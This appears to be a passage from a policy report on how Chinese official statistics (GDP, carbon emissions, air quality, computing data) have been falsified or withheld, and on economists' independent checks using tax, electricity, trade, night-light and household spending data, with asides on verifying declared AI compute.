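When the NBS named the five localities, it said it had recommended punishments but did not specify them. That same week, the State Council and the Communist Party set up a statistics inspection system aimed at each province's top leaders. A South China Morning Post commentary from that year, *Now China must come clean about its national economic data*, called the legal penalties for manipulation light and rarely enforced.

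The legislature amended the Statistics Law in 2024, and Beijing's statistics bureau quotes the penalties now in force at the front of a survey form from January 2026. Under Article 44, a company that supplies false or incomplete data, or that hides or destroys its records, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or between 100,000 and 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) in serious cases. Responsible managers who are public employees also face disciplinary action. The largest fine might deter the owner of a small factory in Kailu, but it is negligible for a company that can afford a large data centre. Such a company would have more to fear from the disciplinary action, if the state owns it, or from losing official favour.

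### Promotions and growth targets

Confessions can't show how common misreporting is or what prompts it, so researchers have looked for signs of it in the figures of all provinces, including those where officials never admitted it.

The best-known attempt is by the political scientist Jeremy Wallace. He reasoned that if officials inflate GDP to advance their careers, they should do it most when a post is about to change hands or has just done so. They should also leave alone related figures that nobody judges them on, such as electricity use. In *Juking the Stats?* (2014), he therefore calculated for each province and year

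gap = reported GDP growth − growth in electricity use

and compared years in which the province got a new governor or party secretary with years in which it did not. He had data for 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009. The gap was 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points larger in turnover years, and controlling for industrial growth, income per head and the size of the service sector barely changed the result. Quarterly data for 2001 to 2008, with electricity production in place of consumption, gave an effect of between 1 and slightly over 1.5 points. The gap also fell sharply in the year after a turnover, as it would if new leaders were deflating the figures they had inherited.

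The gap could also widen if departing leaders really do stimulate the economy by spending on things that use little electricity. Wallace checked the likeliest channels, services and construction, and still found the effect. Under-reporting electricity use would widen the gap too, and officials had some reason to do so after 2006, when the central government began pressing provinces to use less energy. But electricity figures are harder to falsify than GDP because power companies meter and bill for electricity.

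Wallace's result is decent evidence that careers affect the figures, but the effect is too small to explain the padding that officials confessed to. Even if a province's leadership changed every second year and nobody ever removed the padding, one extra percentage point of growth at each change would raise reported GDP by only about 5% over a decade, far less than the cuts in Tianjin or Jilin. His design could not have detected the rest, because padding by the same amount every year does not affect the difference between turnover years and other years.

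Very few Chinese provinces report growth just below their target, while many report growth just above it, according to a working paper by Zhang and colleagues described in Good Authority's *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable*. Falsification could produce this pattern, but so could real spending, such as a governor approving another motorway to avoid missing the target. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, tried to separate the two by using a machine-learning model to predict a plausible growth rate for each province, then counting any reported growth above that rate as falsified. The model may underpredict a real boom, in which case this method would count real growth as false.

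The central government has long known about the falsification. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who ran Liaoning and later became premier, told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he looked at electricity, rail freight and bank loans instead. Beijing still judged officials by GDP. In *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, Nian (2023) points to a lack of alternatives, since Beijing learns less about local conditions from the press and public protest than a more open government would. Wallace adds that auditing is expensive, and that an inflated figure may signal that an official understands how the system works.

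### False coal samples in the carbon market

China opened a national market for carbon emissions in July 2021. It gave each of about 2,160 power companies free allowances based on its electricity output and a benchmark for emissions per unit. A company that emitted more than its allowances covered had to buy more, and one that emitted less could sell the surplus. Unlike a county head with a growth target, a power company therefore gained by reporting a smaller number.

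Most of these companies calculated their carbon dioxide emissions from the tonnes of coal they burned and the coal's carbon content, rather than measuring what left their chimneys. A plant is supposed to sample its coal each month and have a laboratory test the carbon content. Plants without test results had to use a default value, which the government had set very high to encourage testing. But the government announced this value only in December 2019, and the market's first accounts covered emissions from 2019 and 2020. By then the plants had burned nearly all of the 2019 coal, and many had kept no samples. Dialogue Earth reports that some observers blame this timing for the frauds, because companies could avoid the high default value only by producing test results for coal that no longer existed.

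In the first known case of falsified carbon data, which became public in July 2021, a plant in Ordos, Inner Mongolia, had altered the dates on its carbon tests. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment then sent 31 teams around the country between October and December. The teams tested coal samples themselves and compared companies' reports with the underlying records. In March 2022 the ministry published its findings on four service firms, which S&P Global (2022) described individually.

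Zhongtan Nengtou, a consultancy, knew that some clients had not kept their monthly samples and advised them to prepare fake ones. It also forged test reports and promised in its contract to turn a plant's carbon account from a loss into a profit. Liaoning Dongmei, a testing institute, received samples in bulk but issued a separate report for each month, with false sampling and testing dates. SinoCarbon and Qingdao Xinuo were verifiers, responsible for catching such falsification. At SinoCarbon, the people who signed the verification reports had not done the verification. Qingdao Xinuo's staff "walked around and took pictures" at the plants, and wrote that they had checked original coal records when there were none.

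The failure came at the sampling step. A laboratory can analyse a lump of coal correctly and still produce a false result if the plant never burned that coal. Automatic monitoring has the same weakness. At a company in Guangdong, inspectors found a monitor analysing diluted wastewater while the real discharge contained 6.9 times the permitted ammonia nitrogen, according to Enviliance's *China's MEE announces violations on false reporting of automated monitoring data*. Once a plant has burned its coal, inspectors cannot sample it again. They would have the same problem with a declared training run, though they can always go back and count chips.

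The usual explanation for the verifiers' failure to stop the falsification is that auditors won't offend the clients who pay them, but this fits the verifiers less well than it fits Zhongtan Nengtou, which worked for the plants. Chen and Li point out in *Regulating Emissions Data Quality, Cost, and Intergovernmental Relations* that provincial governments organise verification and hire the verifiers in the national market. The rules also forbid verifiers to advise the companies they check. Some earlier local markets let companies choose or pay their verifiers, and researchers had warned about this conflict of interest, but the national market had supposedly removed it.

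It had given the verifiers little reason to look hard, though. Dialogue Earth reports that provinces set aside little money for verification and preferred local agencies to better-qualified ones from elsewhere. China Policy's *cracking down on carbon cowboys* says that the law set no penalty for verifiers that committed fraud, so regulators could do little more than shame them in public. SinoCarbon blamed Covid quarantine rules and said that companies had deceived it with false documents. The firm is unlikely to have lacked expertise, since it had helped the ministry design the market. Verifiers mostly checked documents, and the fraud had taken place before those documents were produced.

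The companies had even less to fear. Dialogue Earth puts the Ordos fraud at no less than 1 million tonnes of allowances, worth $7 million, or roughly 45 million yuan. China Policy gives 2 million tonnes and 100 million yuan. The two accounts agree on the price, at about 50 yuan a tonne, but not on the quantity. The maximum fine was 30,000 yuan. On the lower estimate, a plant that escaped detection saved 45 million yuan, while one that was caught had to pay for its allowances after all, plus the fine. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays on average whenever

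(1 − p) × 45,000,000 > p × 30,000,

which is true until p exceeds 99.9%. This ignores damage to the company's reputation, but no realistic inspection rate could have made up for so small a fine. In the event, the Ordos plant bought its allowances and paid no extra penalty, according to China Policy.

These tonnages may overstate the error in the emissions figures. Because the default value was higher than the carbon content of most coal, a plant that faked a test could have reported a figure fairly close to the truth and still saved a million allowances. Nobody can check this now because the coal is gone. Zhang Xiliang, who led the market's design, argues that many of the problems came from inexperience and that exploiting loopholes in the coal rules was legal. He has an obvious interest in defending the market, although a 2021 survey did find that most participants wanted more training in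 nearly every part of it. One of the four accused firms complained that the ministry had exaggerated, and the ministry rejected the complaint, according to Carbon Pulse's *China's environmental regulator rejects company plea over emission data fraud accusations*.

The ministry replaced the default value and tightened its reporting rules in 2022, and more detailed guidelines for reporting and verification took effect in 2023. But in June 2022, with the economy under strain, it let companies that had tested their coal in at least three months of a year use the average for the remaining months. A plant could therefore choose to test when its coal was low in carbon. The incentive to cheat will probably grow. The market now covers about 8 billion tonnes of CO2, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute, and the government plans to begin replacing the benchmarks with an absolute cap by 2027.

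### Data that stopped appearing

Officials can stop publishing an awkward figure instead of falsifying it. In 2023 the NBS temporarily stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate, and a series on land sales ended the same year, during a property slump. Hale (2025), in *The problem with China's unreliable data*, reports that China has discontinued a number of series and further restricted researchers' access. Holz (2020) found that when the figures should show a marked slowdown, the NBS removes data that reveal the poor quality of its statistics.

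China has never published a quarterly breakdown of GDP into consumption, investment and net exports, though every other large economy does. Of the 40 emerging economies that one consultancy tracks, only four others leave it out, and all four depend on oil and gas. Without the breakdown, nobody outside the NBS can tell whether two seemingly conflicting measures of investment are both right. China's monthly measure of investment in fixed assets was down 1.7% in 2025 when Hale wrote, and its property component had been falling since 2022, yet the investment figure within annual GDP has never declined. They could both be right, because only the monthly measure includes land sales. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund gave China's national accounts a C on a scale from A to D. Beijing objected that its accounts start from production, which it considers the appropriate approach.

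Economists who fill such gaps with their own estimates take a risk. In December 2024 Gao Shanwen, chief economist at a Chinese securities firm, told an audience in Washington that nobody knew China's true growth rate. He guessed it had averaged about 2% in recent years, against an official rate of nearly 5%. By January he no longer held his job, and he made no known public appearance until the following autumn. Hale doesn't say who, if anyone, ordered his silence. But a speech Gao gave in Shenzhen, also in December 2024, listing contradictions in the data was still censored online almost a year later.

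Chinese institutions have also withheld data on computing. They used to take part eagerly in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers based on results that operators submit. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines as tensions with the United States rose and Washington restricted chip exports. In the November 2025 list, the fastest Chinese system ran at less than 0.1 exaflops and the fastest American one at about 1.8, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. (The headline's figure compares two different kinds of computing.) Dongarra thinks China probably has much faster machines than the list suggests. A reader who did not know about the withdrawal would conclude that China had fallen far behind.

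China still publishes national totals for its computing power, but they don't let anyone look up a particular machine. Beijing's statistics bureau also surveys builders on the value of the computing infrastructure they constructed during the year. These figures would be a useful check on the official totals, but according to a note on the survey form, they are limited to the statistical system and related departments and are "not published for now".

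The motive for withholding computing data differs from a county's motive for inflating GDP. Chang-Tai Hsieh, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Hale that China's leaders have come to see the country as surrounded by enemies and believe that openness only helps those enemies. If he is right, a central government that considers the information dangerous to share would be a bigger obstacle to a truthful declaration of AI chips than careless or ambitious local officials.

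### Who gets exposed

It is tempting to add up the admitted cases and conclude something about how often Chinese data are false. The cases can't support that, because

published cases = cases committed × share detected × share made public,

and outsiders see only the left-hand side. The burst of confessions in 2017 and 2018 came when central investigators were looking harder and Beijing had a policy reason to talk down growth. Falsification may well have been declining at the time. The combined GDP of the provinces exceeded the national figure by 4.8 trillion yuan in 2014 but by only 2.8 trillion in 2016.

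Some evidence suggests that the places exposed had some of the worst data. CUHK (2019), a summary of research from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports that economists who compared official growth with night-time light, tax revenue, freight and other indicators ranked Tianjin, Liaoning and Inner Mongolia at the bottom for data quality. So the investigators do not seem to have picked their targets purely for political reasons. But they missed a good deal. Jilin and Heilongjiang, which cut their GDP figures by more than a fifth after the census, were not among the governments whose confessions were widely reported in early 2018.

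The larger bias is that in nearly every case above, a central body accused someone below it or outside the government: the NBS accused counties, auditors accused provinces, and the environment ministry accused private consultants. In January 2018, as Inner Mongolia and Binhai were admitting to false figures, the head of the NBS said that local fraud had not impaired the national statistics, according to BloombergQuint's *This Is How China's Regions Fare in the Fake GDP Data Stakes* (2018). He may have been right, since the bureau discounts what the provinces send it, but no independent body in China could have contradicted him. The case against one of his predecessors, Wang Bao'an, gave no evidence either way. Wang had led the NBS for nine months when the party's anti-corruption agency placed him under investigation in January 2016. The party accused him of disloyalty, superstition and corruption,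 and a court sentenced him to life in prison for taking 153 million yuan in bribes. Neither the party's published charges nor the conviction mentioned false statistics.

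## Independent estimates of China's GDP growth

Economists outside mainland China have tried to check whether the national statistics are as sound as the NBS claims. They can't recount the output of tens of millions of businesses, so they estimate growth from other measures that rise and fall with output, preferably ones that the compilers of GDP don't control. They have used freight, tax payments, shopping habits, foreign customs records and the brightness of cities at night. Their answers differ in size and sometimes in direction.

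### Li Keqiang's three indicators

The best-known substitute for China's official GDP figures is based on a remark by the politician Li Keqiang. In 2007 he said that he followed Liaoning province's economy through electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead of GDP. The remark became public in 2010 through a leaked cable, and *The Economist* combined the three series into an index the same year.

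The index uses electricity use, freight and lending because factories need electricity, their goods have to travel, and firms borrow when they expand. Power companies and railways also charge for what they deliver, so they have their own reasons to count it properly. An analyst builds the index by averaging the yearly growth rates of the three series. The weights are a matter of judgement, however, and can determine whether the index shows any growth. Suppose electricity use grows by 2% and lending by 14%, while freight falls by 8%. With equal weights, the index grows by 2.7%. If freight counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, it does not grow.

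The index also suits Liaoning, a province of heavy industry, better than China as a whole. A law firm or a software company adds to GDP while using little electricity and sending nothing by rail, so the index tends to show a slowdown whenever services grow faster than industry. During the Covid pandemic it overstated growth instead, because it did not capture the fall in retail sales, air travel and property.

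### Rebuilding the accounts from tax records

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough reconstruction. It starts with the gap between the provinces' combined GDP and the national figure. The provinces' total was 4 to 6% below the national figure in the mid-1990s, but it rose above that figure after 2003 and then stayed about 5% higher. From 2003 the entire gap was in industry, which means that the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) was reducing the provinces' industrial output figures and accepting most of the rest.

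The share of industrial output produced by large firms suggests that the markdown did not keep up with the exaggeration. Between the 2004 and 2008 censuses, the share from firms above the reporting threshold rose from 80% to 88%, as expected in a growing economy where more firms pass the threshold each year. Yet the official figures imply that this share fell by about 6 percentage points between 2013 and 2016. For that to be true, very small firms and the self-employed must have grown unusually fast, and the NBS releases no firm-level data for those businesses.

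To get a growth rate, the economists turned to value-added tax (VAT). A firm pays VAT on its sales minus its purchases from other firms, which is close to what it contributes to GDP. China taxed most industrial goods at 17% until 2018. If the effective rate stays the same, tax revenue and true output should grow together, so

adjusted industrial output this year = adjusted industrial output last year × (1 + growth in industrial VAT revenue).

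They had two reasons to trust the tax data more than the output data. Since 2005, a computer network has let the tax authorities compare the tax a firm claims on its purchases with the tax its supplier paid on the sale. Until 2016, the central government also took three-quarters of the revenue, so a province that invented taxable output would have had to hand over real money to the central government.

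Between 2009 and 2016, industrial VAT revenue grew by an average of 5.3% a year, 3.4 points slower than official industrial output. Industry was about a third of GDP, so using VAT growth instead of the official figure lowers GDP growth by about 1.1 points a year. Correcting wholesale and retail trade in the same way brings the total reduction to 1.5 points.

The last step reconciles the lower GDP estimate with spending, since GDP is also the sum of consumption, investment and net exports. The economists considered the consumption figures fairly reliable and the trade figures sound, so they took the whole reduction out of investment. But much investment consists of buildings and roads, so lower investment implies lower construction output. They therefore cut construction output, which lowered GDP and investment again, and repeated this until the accounts balanced. This adds roughly a fifth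 to the correction and gives the main result, that official growth was about 1.8 percentage points a year too high from 2010 to 2016.

These are all nominal growth rates, which include inflation. The economists had no price data of their own, so they used the official price indexes to calculate real GDP. China's official real GDP for 2016 was about 13% higher than their estimate.

### A second estimate, and what survives

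Tax revenue can also fall because the tax itself changes, so Chen and colleagues also used another method. They took provincial data for 2000 to 2007, when they thought the exaggeration was milder, and estimated how industrial output moved with electricity use, rail freight, exports and imports, taxes owed to the central government, and night-time light. They then applied the same formula to later values of these indicators to predict what output should have been. Leaving out light and taxes let them extend one version to 2017.

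In his comment on Chen and colleagues, the political economist David Dollar compared the two approaches and found that most of the difference came from 2010 and 2011. The averages below are based on the study's yearly figures from the version of the model without light and taxes.

| Period | Official nominal growth (% a year) | Tax method | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 18.4 | 15.1 | 18.8 |
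| 2012–2016 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 2010–2016 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |

Dollar suspected that tax policy had distorted the first two years. Some export zones exempted goods from VAT. The government withdrew many of these exemptions in the mid-2000s and restored them when the financial crisis hit in 2008, so exports could then recover without bringing in more tax. Hsieh answered a similar question by pointing out that his team had used revenue before export rebates. That deals with rebates, but if a firm was exempt it never paid the tax in the first place. Dollar concluded that the robust finding was an overstatement of about 1 point a year, and that the study had emphasised the less defensible of its two numbers. This seems right, since electricity, freight and trade give no hint of the sharp slowdown in 2010 that the tax data imply. (The study also contains the claim that nominal growth since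 2013 was about half the official rate. Its own table puts it at more than four-fifths.)

The provinces that later confessed offer a rough test of the tax method. It implied that Liaoning's GDP for 2015 was 9% too high, but the province's revised figure for 2016 was 22% lower than the original. For Inner Mongolia it implied 15%, and the revision lowered the figure by 11%. The method thus found the right provinces but was well off on the amounts. Wei Xiong, the other commentator on the study, pointed out that the provinces that confessed had padded their tax revenue as well as their GDP, despite the cost. This probably explains the low estimate for Liaoning, since a method that relies on tax revenue would miss some of the exaggeration.

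By both methods, the large coastal provinces, including Guangdong and Zhejiang, had fairly good data. About ten provinces in the northeast and the interior accounted for much of the error. Hsieh did not think the national figures were far from the truth, and said he had found similar inconsistencies in Singapore's.

The statistical model is also biased because it uses the provinces' figures from before 2008 as the standard. Any exaggeration that was already normal by then stays in the prediction, so the paper describes its estimate of the overstatement as a lower bound.

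### Light at night

Satellites have recorded the brightness of the earth's surface at night for decades, and no Chinese official can edit the images. People who earn more light more homes, shops and streets. To turn light into an estimate of growth, economists need to know how much extra GDP normally goes with extra light. They can estimate this from places whose statistics they trust, and then apply

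expected GDP growth = e × growth in light,

where e, the elasticity, is the percentage rise in GDP that goes with a 1% rise in light.

Suppose e is 0.3 in the trusted places, and a province reports GDP growth of 9% over a period when its light grew by 20%. Its expected growth is 0.3 × 20%, or 6%, so the province appears to have added 3 points. But if e is 0.45 in that province because its growth comes from factories that work by day, expected growth is 9% and its report was accurate. The satellite measures light well enough, so the main doubt is about the value of e.

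Researchers can make the same comparison between political systems. If a 10% rise in light goes with a 3% rise in reported GDP in democracies and a 4% rise in autocracies, they could infer that autocracies inflate their growth by a third. This assumes that light has the same relationship to true output in both groups. But autocracies may have more mining and heavy industry, or may electrify their villages at a different stage, and either would change the relationship between light and reported GDP even if nobody lied. Researchers can try to adjust for such differences only where they have data. Even a sound result would be an average across many countries, and so weak evidence of how much China in particular exaggerates.

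Night-light studies of China have pointed in opposite directions. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin titled their 2017 paper *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*. Chen and colleagues cite them as having used light as an independent measure of economic activity. In the discussion of the tax study, Jonathan Wright said that Hu and Yao used satellite light and no Chinese data, and found about twice as much misreporting as the tax study did.

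A change of satellite also made the readings before and after 2010 incomparable, so Chen and colleagues had to fill in that year's growth from 2009 and 2011. The series they used ends in 2013, before the slowdown that economists now debate.

### What households buy

Statisticians calculate real growth by subtracting inflation from nominal growth, so if they underestimate inflation, they overstate real growth by the same amount. Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu (2016) checked China's inflation figures without collecting prices, using a method that the American Economic Association's *Do Chinese government inflation data hold up to scrutiny?* (2016) describes for general readers. The method relies on the Engel curve, which shows that families spend a smaller share of their budget on food and other necessities as they get richer.

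Every year a sample of urban Chinese families keeps a diary of what it buys. Suppose that in one year, families with real spending of 10,000 yuan spend 45% of it on food, and families with 12,000 yuan spend 40%. Five years later, a family that still has 10,000 yuan after adjustment for official inflation spends 40% on food, as the 12,000-yuan families did before. If tastes have not changed, the most likely explanation is that it can really buy as much as they could, and that the official index has exaggerated the rise in prices. True prices would be 10/12 of the official level, so the index would have overstated inflation by about 3.6% a year.

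Between 1995 and 2000, families across China's provinces shifted their spending in this way for many kinds of goods. These shifts imply that prices fell by 8 or 9% a year, while the official inflation rate was about zero. If so, China's real growth in those years was higher than reported. But at that rate, prices would have fallen by more than a third in five years. Shoppers would likely have noticed such a large fall, so the direction of the estimate is probably more reliable than its size.

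In 2006–2008 the pattern reversed. Families behaved as though they were poorer than the official figures implied, and the method put inflation in 2007 and 2008 at 15 to 20% a year, compared with the reported figure of about 5%. A pig disease had caused a pork shortage that raised pork prices by 87%. This could have distorted the estimate, because the method uses food to measure wealth, but the shift again appeared across all categories of goods.

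The method has other weaknesses. It covers only consumption by urban households, which leaves out investment and the countryside. The survey also under-represents rich families, and new products can change how people spend in ways unrelated to their real income.

The economists described the official figures as "too smooth" because the figures had missed a period of unusually fast growth and a burst of inflation. One possible explanation was political, since a government may like to report steady growth and low inflation. Another was technical, since prices are hard to measure when shops keep replacing goods with slightly better, more expensive ones. They thought the technical explanation was more likely, partly because of Holz's work on the statistics. A similar analysis found that the United States had overstated its inflation in the 1990s.

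### Other countries' export records

*Is China Fudging its GDP Figures?* (Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, 2019) uses China's imports as a benchmark for its GDP, measuring them by the exports to China that all its trading partners record. Beijing cannot alter those records. A booming economy buys more from abroad, and the paper found that imports and GDP move closely together in countries with good statistics.

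They used imports to choose among other indicators rather than to estimate GDP directly, since imports are mostly goods and can change for reasons unrelated to GDP. They combined various Chinese data series into indexes, each a weighted average designed to capture as much as possible of what its series had in common. Then they tested how closely each index tracked China's imports, as reported by its trading partners. If an index tracked imports better than official GDP did, they considered it a better guide to the economy's ups and downs.

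An earlier version, *Is China Fudging its Figures?* (2015), covered 2000 to 2014. Its best index combined electricity and rail freight, both from Li's list, with raw materials and retail sales. It left out bank lending, which is also on Li's list. The 2019 version settled on eight indicators, which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco now publishes as an index. The bank's *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker* lists them as consumer sentiment, electricity production, exports, fixed-asset investment, new floor space, industrial production, rail freight and retail sales.

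All eight series describe activity inside China, and several come from Chinese official sources. The economists warn in VoxChina's *Verifying China’s COVID-19 Recovery Using the FRBSF China CAT* that any indicator produced in China might contain errors or manipulation. They guarded against this by using the foreign records to select the series. That protects the index against series that had already stopped following the economy at the time of selection, but not against a series that officials begin to distort afterwards.

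The 2015 paper found that GDP figures became markedly more informative after 2008. This seems at first to contradict the tax study, in which Chen and colleagues concluded that the official figures got worse after that year.

### Smoothing and constant inflation

Both can be true, because the two groups measured different things. One way of writing down the possible errors is

reported growth = trend + s × (true growth − trend) + c.

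Here c is a constant number of percentage points that the statisticians or their sources add every year, and s is the share of each boom or slump that appears in the figures. In honest and accurate statistics, c is 0 and s is 1. The table shows an invented economy with a trend of 6%, first with 2 points added every year and then with three-quarters of each fluctuation removed.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
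|---|---|---|---|---|
| True growth (%) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Constant inflation (c = 2) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Smoothing (s = 0.25) | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |

If official figures overstate growth by the same amount every year, reported growth still rises and falls with actual growth. The figures would therefore pass a test of whether GDP follows imports, even though they put GDP almost 6% too high after three years. Smoothing hides the slump while it is happening but leaves the reported size of the economy about right by the end. Fernald and colleagues tested for something close to smoothing, while the tax study tested mainly for constant overstatement.

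China's official GDP figures show signs of smoothing. Fernald and colleagues found them unusually smooth from 2013 on. The San Francisco Fed's *How Severe Is China's Slowdown?* repeated the point in 2019, but also reported that the official growth rate of 6.2% for the second quarter of that year was in line with the bank's index. So the figures could be too smooth over several years and still be about right in a particular quarter.

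The pressure to smooth may come from the growth target that the premier usually announces to the national legislature each year. In his comment on the tax study, Xiong suggested that the NBS may not generally want to exaggerate growth but may be reluctant to report a figure far below the target. Richard Cooper, another participant in the discussion, recalled a year when the target was 6.5 to 7%, the reported rate was 6.7%, and the head of the NBS explained that this rounded up to 7%.

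The two errors look different over a whole cycle but are hard to tell apart in a long slowdown. The economist Jason Furman raised this in the discussion of the paper by Chen and colleagues. If growth in the invented economy drops permanently to 4% while the statisticians still treat 6% as the trend, they will report 5.5% every year. That is 1.5 percentage points too high, just as if they had been adding a constant. Hsieh replied that nominal GDP had become smoother after 2007, but he was not confident about what that meant because the NBS adjusts the data.

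Smoothing would also matter under a ceiling on AI chips, because inspectors would be late to learn of a sudden build-up if a state smoothed its declarations.

### Growth since 2022

Growth in recent years is more sharply disputed because the gap between official and independent estimates is wider. Official growth has been close to 5% a year. Gao Shanwen put it at about 2% for the two or three years before December 2024, though he called this speculation, and he reportedly faced serious consequences for saying it. If he was right for three years, the overstatement in those years alone would have left official GDP about 9% too high by the end of them.

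| Source | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Official figures | Recent years | Near 5% |
| Gao Shanwen | Two to three years to 2024 | About 2% |
| Chang-Tai Hsieh | 2025 | Below 5%, no figure given |
| San Francisco Fed index | Last quarter of 2025 | Below trend, as is official GDP |

Hsieh has grown more critical since 2019. He told Hale that tax data suggest the problems with the national total have worsened, and he compared the government's insistence on high growth to the emperor's new clothes. He admits that his reasoning is partly intuitive, saying that "everyone knows in their bones that that number is low".

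The stronger part of the sceptics' case is the conflict between the two measures of investment. The monthly measure was falling in 2025, with its property component down 14.7%, while the measure used in GDP has never declined. Hale reports that Logan Wright of Rhodium Group, an American research firm, thinks the NBS has not explained what offset the fall. Investment is a large share of GDP, officially 42.7% in 2016. If it is now about 40%, and the official GDP growth rate of 5% includes 5% growth in investment, then GDP growth would be 5 − (0.4 × 5), or 3%, if investment did not grow at all. If investment fell by 1.7%, as the monthly measure had by late 2025, GDP growth would be about 2.3%, close to Gao's guess.

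That calculation depends on the monthly series, which is one of the worst in Chinese statistics. Chen and colleagues found that by 2015 it exceeded the investment figure in the national accounts by 38% of GDP, far more than the land and used equipment it includes could explain. A fall in the series might partly reflect local officials removing past exaggeration, in which case actual investment would have fallen less or not at all. In a speech in Shenzhen, Gao also calculated how much other countries' economies had suffered when property bubbles burst, and contrasted this with the absence of any such effect in China's GDP.

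Sceptics of China's official growth rate do not always think it is too high. Daniel Rosen, a co-founder of Rhodium, and Beibei Bao recalculated China's national accounts for 2008 and concluded that the official growth rate of 9% was, if anything, an underestimate.

By contrast, the San Francisco index gives the official figures some support. Poleg, who charts the index on his website, notes that both it and reported GDP were below trend in the last quarter of 2025. But each is measured against its own trend, on a scale that removes the average growth rate. If China grew by 2% a year while reporting 5%, and both rates dipped a little at the end of 2025, the chart would look the same. So the index is evidence that the official figures moved in the correct direction that quarter, but it can't show whether growth was nearer to 5% or 2%.

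Prices add another source of disagreement. Real growth is roughly

real growth = nominal growth − change in the GDP deflator,

where the deflator is the price index for everything the economy produces. China has recently shown signs of deflation, so statisticians are subtracting a negative number. If nominal growth is 4% and the deflator falls by 1%, real growth is 5%. An economist who accepts the nominal figure but thinks that prices actually rose by 1% would put real growth at 3%.

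A deflator can distort real growth even when the price data are accurate. Suppose a factory turns 60 yuan of materials into goods worth 100 yuan, adding 40 yuan of value. The next year it makes the same quantity of goods from the same quantity of materials, but materials cost 10% less and the goods sell for 5% less. Its value added is now 95 − 54, or 41 yuan. If statisticians adjust that figure only for the fall in the price of the goods, they get 41 ÷ 0.95, or about 43 yuan, and record real growth of nearly 8% even though output did not change. When the price of materials rises faster than the price of finished goods, the same method understates growth.

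Eswar Prasad, a former IMF official, noticed that China's nominal growth fluctuates while its real growth is smooth, and took this as a sign of problems with the deflators. He also thought GDP might be too low in one respect, because statisticians have tended to miss part of the growing service sector. None of the tax-based estimates can show whether the deflators are accurate, because they correct nominal GDP and then use the official deflator.

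In the discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper, Prasad told a story that may help explain why so few alternative estimates come from inside the Chinese government. A former senior official who distrusted the GDP figures once presented the State Council with his own, significantly different measure. Within two weeks, the NBS wrote to tell him that only the NBS could legally gather GDP data.

### How proxies wear out

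A proxy for GDP growth is reliable only as long as its relationship to the economy stays the same and nobody has a reason to manipulate it, and neither condition has held in China.

Investment is the clearest case of tampering. In 2014 Xu Xianchun, then a deputy head of the NBS, said publicly that local statistical offices inflated fixed-asset investment because some regions set unrealistic investment targets and used them to assess lower-level governments. Officials also inflated tax revenue, though to a lesser extent. Under Party rules from the late 1990s, superiors were to judge local officials on the growth of fiscal revenue as well as the economy, and the provinces that admitted to falsifying data had inflated both. Outsiders who used tax revenue as an independent check on GDP were therefore relying on a figure that officials had a motive to inflate.

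Officials may also have manipulated electricity figures, but this is less certain. Once Li was premier and his preferred indicators were public, any provincial official could work out which three figures to manipulate. Chen and colleagues still thought electricity use was unlikely to be manipulated. The reliability of electricity data matters for AI compute as well as GDP, since electricity use is an obvious check on a declared data centre.

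Bank lending failed as an indicator for a different reason. After the government launched its stimulus at the end of 2008, local governments borrowed heavily, and much of the money went into infrastructure instead of production. New loans therefore stopped being a useful guide to GDP growth, even if the loan figures were accurate. Chen and colleagues dropped bank loans from their model because of this history and the results of their statistical tests.

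The growth of services also made the model less reliable. Services rose from about 43% of GDP in 2007 to 52% in 2017. When the economists used their model to predict all of provincial GDP instead of industry alone, it implied that official growth in 2015 was overstated by more than 5 percentage points. They did not believe this result. The model had been fitted to the industrial economy of 2000 to 2007, so it could not properly account for the rise of services and counted part of that change as exaggeration. Someone who had only that version of the model and no other estimate for comparison might well have concluded that Chinese growth had almost stopped.

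By 2016 China had replaced its separate tax on services with VAT, which cut short another series because revenue from before and after the change is not comparable. Extending the tax method to the years now in dispute requires correcting for this change.

Other countries' records of their exports to China are the hardest of these proxies for Chinese officials to influence, but they can also stop tracking the economy. Tariffs can change a country's imports even if its output stays the same. Fernald and colleagues examined how closely imports follow GDP in countries with good statistics, but only for the period before the trade war between the United States and China.

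## Pollution measured by instruments rather than by reports

Economists can't measure a country's whole output, so they use proxies such as freight or night-time light and have to judge how closely these follow it. Pollution is easier to check because an instrument can measure the dust or sulphur in the air, and anyone with another instrument, a satellite or a station downwind can measure it again. Researchers have used such measurements to check Chinese cities' air quality figures, power plants' readings from their own chimneys, and emissions of a gas that an international treaty bans.

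### Days just below the line

In 2000, large Chinese cities began publishing a daily Air Pollution Index. Local officials averaged the readings from a city's monitoring stations over 24 hours for each of three pollutants, converted each average into an index and published the highest. This was usually the index for PM10, which consists of particles no more than 10 micrometres across. For concentrations between 50 and 350 micrograms per cubic metre of air, the conversion was

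index = 50 + 0.5 × (concentration − 50).

A concentration of 150 therefore gave exactly 100, the national standard. Any day at or below 100 counted as a "blue sky day".

Officials had reason to care about that line because air quality made up 20% of the environmental grade that the central government gave each city between 2006 and 2010. A city got full marks if more than 85% of its days were blue sky days, none if fewer than 30% were, and a proportionate share in between. A rise from 100 to 101, a difference of only 2 micrograms, was enough to stop a day from counting as a blue sky day.

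If nobody interferes, an index slightly below 100 should be about as common as one slightly above it. In *Seeing Through the Smog*, the consultant Steven Andrews compared the number of days at 96–100 with the number at 101–105 in the cities' daily reports.

| City | Early year | Days below / above the line | Later year | Days below / above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | 2000 | 21 / 20 | 2007 | 48 / 0 |
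| Shenyang | 2000 | 16 / 12 | 2003 | 77 / 1 |
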